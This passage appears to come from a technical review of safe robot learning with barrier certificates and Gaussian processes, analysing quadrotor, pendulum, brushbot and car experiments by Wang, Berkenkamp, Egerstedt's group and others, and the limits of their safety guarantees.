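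The vertical position, measured downwards, is z, and the vertical speed is w. The horizontal coordinates are x₁ and x₂, with speeds v₁ and v₂. The function allows heights from 0.2 to 1.4 metres, and its only adjustable number is μ. The maximum vertical speed it allows is 1/√μ, at the middle of this height range.

During learning, μ fell from 6.3 to 0.6. The permitted speed therefore rose from 0.40 to 1.29 metres a second, and the volume of the certified region grew by a factor of 3.2. The region grew only in vertical speed, because the designer had fixed the range of positions in advance. The quadrotor stayed inside the region throughout.

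A short calculation shows how good this result is. On the edge of the region h is zero, so the certificate requires dh/dt ≥ 0. For a level quadrotor that is a distance s below mid-height, descending at speed w and accelerating upwards at a,

dh/dt = −2w(s/0.36 − μa)

The quadrotor therefore needs an upward acceleration of at least s/(0.36μ). This minimum is greatest near the lower boundary, where s = 0.6. It is 0.26 m/s² there for μ = 6.3 and 2.78 m/s² for μ = 0.6.

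If the thrust limit refers to the assumed mass, and if flight is level and the wind is horizontal, the heavy quadrotor can accelerate upwards at most at (1.8/1.4 − 1) times gravity, or about 2.80 m/s². No μ below 0.595 is then safe, so the loop stopped almost exactly at the physical limit.

The quadrotor has only 0.025 m/s² more acceleration available than it needs, which leaves hardly any room for the uncertainty penalty. With k = 3, σ would have to be below 0.01 m/s². The published value of μ may be rounded, and a true value of 0.64 would allow a σ of about 0.07 m/s². But leaning into the wind would reduce the available acceleration to about 2.76 m/s², slightly less than μ = 0.6 requires.

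The extra weight makes the error grow with the thrust, from 0.4 times gravity when the quadrotor hovers to 0.51 times gravity at full thrust. A model trained only on hovering would predict a braking acceleration of 3.92 m/s² and could certify μ = 0.42. That value would allow the quadrotor to descend at 1.53 metres a second, too fast to stop in time. The final value of 0.6 is consistent with measurements taken close to full thrust, but Algorithm 1 does not ensure that the quadrotor takes them.

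The formula for dh/dt also explains why the verification points are denser for downward speeds. The likely reason is that a descending quadrotor can brake at only 2.80 m/s², while a climbing one can brake at the full acceleration of gravity. The lack of reverse thrust is an unlikely reason, because reverse thrust would push the quadrotor down.

At the top and bottom of the region, w is zero, so h and dh/dt are both zero whatever the command. A check there has no margin, so it covers no neighbourhood, and a check slightly further in covers only part of the distance to the boundary, so no finite set of checks can certify the whole region. A direct calculation like the one above could handle these two places, but the paper does not include one.

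The hand-chosen shape has a larger gap because the barrier function contains no angles. Commands to rotate do not appear in the filter's inequality, so the filter can adjust only the thrust. Thrust alone cannot stop a level quadrotor from drifting sideways or an upside-down one from falling, yet h ≥ 0 can hold in both cases. The certificate can therefore hold only for nearly level flight close to the vertical path, not throughout the set h ≥ 0.

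Wang and colleagues report no repeated trials of this experiment. A single run in which the quadrotor stays in the safe region is compatible with a high failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 runs without an exit. They also report no comparison with another method, such as exploring the same region at random or under a Lyapunov certificate, so the experiment does not show how much the choice of measurement points contributed.

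### The flight through a fan

Wang's dissertation adds a hardware test. A Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor, flew through the ring of a bladeless Dyson fan and hovered in the air stream without crashing, although its motors were weak compared with the wind. To make predictions fast enough during flight, Wang replaced the full Gaussian process with a sparse-spectrum version, which approximates the unknown function with a limited number of sine and cosine waves. On the recorded flight data, its predictions were about as accurate as the full model's.

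The flight is good evidence that a small quadrotor can learn a strong disturbance quickly enough to use what it learns in its controller, but it did not test the certified region. Wang kept the Crazyflie clear of the fan by planning a path inside a narrow safety corridor, and he reports no flight in which a real quadrotor enlarged its certified region.

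## Later work by Egerstedt's group and other approaches to safe learning

Berkenkamp and colleagues used Lyapunov functions to let a robot enlarge its own safe region in 2016, before Wang and colleagues did so with barrier certificates. Other researchers had combined Gaussian processes with reachability analysis in 2014. Egerstedt's group later applied barrier certificates to robots whose dynamics change and to robots that learn a task by trial and error.

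### Lyapunov regions and reachable sets

The 2016 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues certifies one fixed controller. The designer supplies the controller, a Lyapunov function V and a small region in which V is sure to fall. The computer then looks for the largest c such that V falls wherever V ≤ c, even under the worst plausible model error.

Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, this one fixes the controller, which makes the command a function of the state. An error that depends on the command is then also a function of the state, so the Gaussian process can learn it. The method can therefore handle a robot that is heavier than its model. In a simulated test, a pendulum weighed 0.15 kg, while its model had a mass of 0.10 kg and no friction. The "safe" region computed from the model alone included states from which the pendulum would fall. The region learned from 100 measurements lay inside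 the true safe region. The drawback is that the certificate holds only for the fixed controller, so the robot may travel under another one but has to switch to the certified controller at the edge of the region.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, let the controller change too. In reinforcement learning, a program improves a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Here the controller is a small neural network, and the computer alternates between training it and recomputing its safe region. If a new controller has a smaller safe region, the robot can go back to the old one. In a test on a simulated pendulum, 50 measurements enlarged the region considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

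The designer must know an initial safe controller and Lipschitz constants for the dynamics. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the paper proves that the robot eventually explores at least as much as a competitor that already knows, to a chosen accuracy, the dynamics in its safe set. The practical version loses this guarantee. It also uses k = 2, which the paper acknowledges gives confidence at each state separately, not at all states jointly.

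In their theoretical analyses, both papers also intersect successive confidence intervals, the safeguard against a shrinking region that Wang and colleagues left out.

Reachability analysis also finds the shape of the safe region. It looks for every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the robot out of danger despite any disturbance within a given bound. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, uses this analysis to keep a robot within its constraints as it learns, without restricting it more than necessary.

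The shape of the safe set makes a large difference for Wang and colleagues' simulated quadrotor. At mid-height it has 0.6 metres in which to stop and can brake at 2.80 m/s², so it can safely descend at up to √(2 × 2.80 × 0.6), or 1.83 m/s. The designers' ellipse allows only 1.29 m/s. Across all heights and both upward and downward speeds, the largest safe set has about 2.4 times the area of the ellipse. These figures assume exactly known dynamics and purely vertical flight, but the ellipse appears to exclude more than half of the states the quadrotor could safely use.

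The calculation is easy here because the best manoeuvre is obvious. In general, a computer has to solve a partial differential equation over the whole state space, and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on an approximate solution. Shih, Meier and Rai note in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that engineers often do the computation in advance because it takes so long, assuming perfect knowledge of the dynamics. The result can then be wrong for the real robot.

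The Lyapunov method has a similar problem because it checks a grid of states. With 100 values per state variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 checks and a quadrotor with nine needs 10¹⁸. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid for larger systems. Wang and colleagues use such a grid, in which each verification point has its own radius.

### When the dynamics change

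These methods all assume that the unknown dynamics stay the same, but batteries run down and motors fail. A Gaussian process that still relies on old measurements then makes wrong predictions with a small σ, because σ does not depend on the measured values. Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues, including Egerstedt, drop this assumption in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (2018). They accept that a robot may leave the safe set when its dynamics change abruptly, and look for conditions under which it returns.

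The method works in discrete time steps, and the barrier certificate becomes

h(xₙ₊₁) − h(xₙ) ≥ −ηh(xₙ)

where η is between 0 and 1. Inside the safe set, h may lose at most the fraction η of its value in one step. Outside it, h is negative, and the inequality forces the robot to make up at least the fraction η of the shortfall. If h is a distance and η = 0.1, a robot 10 centimetres outside the set is at most 9 centimetres outside after one step and 3.5 after ten.

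This works only if the model predicts the next state accurately, so the computer corrects the model after every step. Suppose a robot on a line moves by bu in each step, and a fault has changed b from 1 to 2. With u = 1, the old model's prediction is off by 1. An update with step size 0.6 removes 60% of this error, so the estimate of b goes from 1 to 1.6 and then to 1.84. A single measurement cannot determine several parameters at once, but each update still brings the estimates closer to the true values.

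Under the paper's assumptions, a simple argument shows that the robot recovers. If a prediction is accurate to within a set tolerance, a safety margin in the certificate covers the error, and the certificate holds for the real robot. If the prediction is worse than that, the robot may move further out, but the distance between the estimated and true parameters shrinks by at least a fixed amount. That distance cannot fall below zero, so only finitely many such steps can occur. After the last one, the certificate holds at every step and brings the robot back.

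The most restrictive condition is that some available command must always satisfy the certificate for the estimated model. A quadrotor whose motors can no longer carry its weight fails this condition. A single set of parameters must also explain all the data after the change, so the argument does not cover dynamics that keep changing. How far the robot strays from the safe set depends on how wrong the model has become, which nobody knows at the time. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the designer leaves a wide margin between the safe set and real obstacles, because a quadrotor that crashes cannot return to the safe set.

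Ohnishi and colleagues simulated a 27-gram quadrotor moving up and down at random between −3 and 3 metres. After 20 seconds, they made its thrust five times as strong for the same command. Over the next 180 seconds, the quadrotor with the adaptive model converged to the safe set, while one with a Gaussian process approached it slowly. The researchers plot these paths but give no figures for how far the quadrotors strayed. They also note that a Gaussian process can adapt if it gradually forgets old data, so the comparison does not show that Gaussian processes in general adapt poorly.

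The simulation does not fully meet the theorem's conditions, because its barrier functions depend only on height. A quadrotor therefore counts as safe even when it is 10 centimetres from the limit and approaching at five metres a second. At that speed it covers 10 centimetres in the next time step, but the certificate allows only one millimetre. Before the change, full thrust alters the movement by only about two millimetres, so no command satisfies the certificate in this state.

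The hardware test used a brushbot, a small robot that moves when two motors make its brushes vibrate. Its motion depends on the condition of the brushes and the floor, and no simulator for it exists. The brushbot had no initial data, and it explored a square 2.4 metres wide with random commands for five minutes. It can only move forwards, so it would get stuck if it reached the edge facing outwards. The barrier functions therefore include its heading. For the right-hand edge,

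h = 1.2 − x − 0.1|θ + π|

where x is the position in metres and θ is the heading, with θ = −π facing away from the edge. When the robot faces the edge, the last term is 0.31, so h reaches zero 31 centimetres before the edge.

The brushbot stayed inside the square most of the time. The barrier functions sometimes became negative, but the robot returned before the violations became large. The researchers do not count the violations, and some were deliberate, because a separate routine turned the robot inwards whenever it got stuck. After the five minutes, the learned controller drove the robot to the centre in about five seconds, and did so again after the experimenters pushed it away. For the robot to learn this quickly, the researchers had to simplify the model so that forward movement depended only on heading and the motor commands. They say that needing such simplification may be an inherent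 limitation of the method.

### A barrier filter around a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner tries many commands, some of them dangerous. A safety filter can correct these commands before they reach the motors. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019), Cheng, Orosz and colleagues built such a filter from barrier functions and a Gaussian process, and tested it with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG.

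In their first simulation, a pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright. Both algorithms kept it within that limit throughout training when the filter was on, but repeatedly let it swing far beyond the limit without the filter. In the second simulation, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line. Almost all trials without the filter ended in collisions, while the cars in filtered trials never came closer than the required two metres. DDPG did not learn to drive well even with the filter, but it stayed safe, so safety did not depend on successful learning.

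The pendulum result is better than the theory can explain. The model overestimated both mass and length by 40%, so a given torque had about 2.7 times the predicted effect. This error depends on the torque applied, but Cheng and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, assume an error that depends only on the state. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the designer already has a valid safe set, and they cite Wang and colleagues among those who show how hard it is to compute one.

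*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021), also co-authored by Egerstedt, addresses weaknesses in this design. Cheng and colleagues used only barrier functions that are linear in the state, so their safe regions have flat sides and cannot exclude a round obstacle exactly. Emam and colleagues' filter accepts curved boundaries. It considers every combination of the highest and lowest plausible errors, of which there would be 512 for a nine-variable quadrotor. The worst combination gives exactly the penalty k|∂h/∂x|σ in Wang and colleagues' inequality, so the two filters impose the same condition.

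Emam and colleagues add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the certificate's condition at a high penalty when no command satisfies it. The filter then always returns a command, but the safety proof does not cover the steps that use the slack. In the same situation, the 2025 method of Capone and colleagues explores until a safe command becomes available.

A filter also makes learning harder. Suppose it limits a robot's speed to 0.15. Proposals of 0.5 and 0.8 then have the same result, and a learner that attributes the result to its own proposal will be wrong about what a speed of 0.8 does. Cheng and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate the filter's past corrections. Emam and colleagues instead compute the derivative of the filter's output with respect to the proposal. In this example, the derivative is zero when the limit applies and one when it does not, so training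 accounts for the fact that raising a proposal beyond the limit changes nothing.

They tested this with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm, on a wheeled robot among obstacles and on the five-car task. The baselines used the same filter without its derivative, and one also had an imitating network like that of Cheng and colleagues. No method violated safety in these experiments. On the wheeled robot, the derivative alone helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from extra training data generated with the learned model. On the car task, the derivative helped a lot, and the baseline without the imitating network failed to learn a useful controller in several of its ten runs. The difference is probably because the filter can brake or accelerate the car sharply.

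Neither task included the most difficult kind of model error, an error in how the vehicle responds to commands. The wheeled robot's error depended only on its heading, as on a slope, and the controlled car responded to commands exactly as its model predicted. The absence of violations therefore does not show that the filter can handle a vehicle heavier than modeled.

Emam and colleagues also tested whether a controller still works when the obstacles move. During training, the filter keeps the robot away from obstacles, and the learner comes to rate the places around them as unpromising even after they have gone. A "modular" version of the algorithm ignores the filter's future corrections when it estimates future reward, while the filter continues to correct the actual commands. The authors tried each controller on 200 new layouts, both for the wheeled robot and for a simulated quadrotor that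 moves in a vertical plane:

| Controller | Wheeled robot reached goal | Quadrotor reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without obstacles or filter | 81% | 87% |
| Modular version | 63% | 69% |
| Standard version | 17% | 52% |
| Baseline | 21% | 34% |

The modular version recovered most of the performance lost by training around obstacles. For the wheeled robot, the standard version did no better than the baseline, so using the filter's derivative does not by itself help a controller transfer.

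All of these experiments were simulations. The robots learned tasks inside safe sets defined by barrier functions that the designers supplied, whereas Wang and colleagues' quadrotor determined how large its safe set could be.

### Learning the certificate itself

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, have the computer learn the barrier function as well. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a controller that is safe but earns almost no reward, and with no model of the dynamics. The barrier function is

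h(x) = 1 − log(1 + exp(F(x) − F(x₀))) − U(x)

where F is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and U is a function from the designer that exceeds 1 at every unsafe state and is close to zero at typical safe ones. At the starting state h is about 0.31, and at every unsafe state it is negative, whatever the network computes. Training only has to ensure that the robot never steps from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0.

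To do this, the computer searches for counterexamples, which are states inside the set from which the robot might leave it, and adjusts the network to remove them. The search needs no grid, so it might scale to robots with more state variables, but it can miss a counterexample. Wang and colleagues' verification points leave no gaps if their Lipschitz constants are right. CRABS has no comparable guarantee, and Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for an end-to-end formal one. CRABS also measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, which can all be wrong in the same way.

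CRABS had no safety violations on four simulated tasks with pendulums and cart-mounted poles, each run four times. Earlier methods that learn about danger by experiencing it needed at least 80 unsafe attempts even on a simple pendulum. Unfiltered Soft Actor-Critic earned more reward on two of the tasks but had many violations. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier function in CRABS with one they had designed by hand, violations occurred. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma say that learning an accurate model of a larger system would take much more data.

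### Barrier functions outdoors

A certificate also depends on parts of the robot that none of these learning methods model. Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *“Provably Safe” in the Wild*, flew a quadrotor outdoors with a barrier-function controller, an onboard computer and cameras to estimate its state. It failed to stay safe in 4 of 16 tests. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7% to 52%, but even 7% is far above the 0.3% expected at a nominal confidence of 99.7%.

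According to Ho and colleagues, key reasons for the failures were sudden errors in the state estimate, disturbances missing from the model and a delayed response to commands. A Gaussian process could have helped with a steady wind, but not with a gust unlike anything in its data, and it could not have corrected a wrong state estimate. If a robot overestimates its distance from a wall by 10 centimetres, a certificate with γ = 2 per second still allows it to hit the wall at up to 20 centimetres per second.

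Delay can defeat the certificate even when the model and the state estimate are perfect. Suppose the robot drives at its speed limit γh, but its speed responds to the distance it had T seconds earlier. Then

dh/dt = −γh(t − T)

The robot stops short of the wall only if γT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. With γ = 2, it can tolerate a delay of 0.18 seconds. Raising γ to 10 lets the robot use more of its safe set but reduces the tolerable delay to 0.037 seconds.
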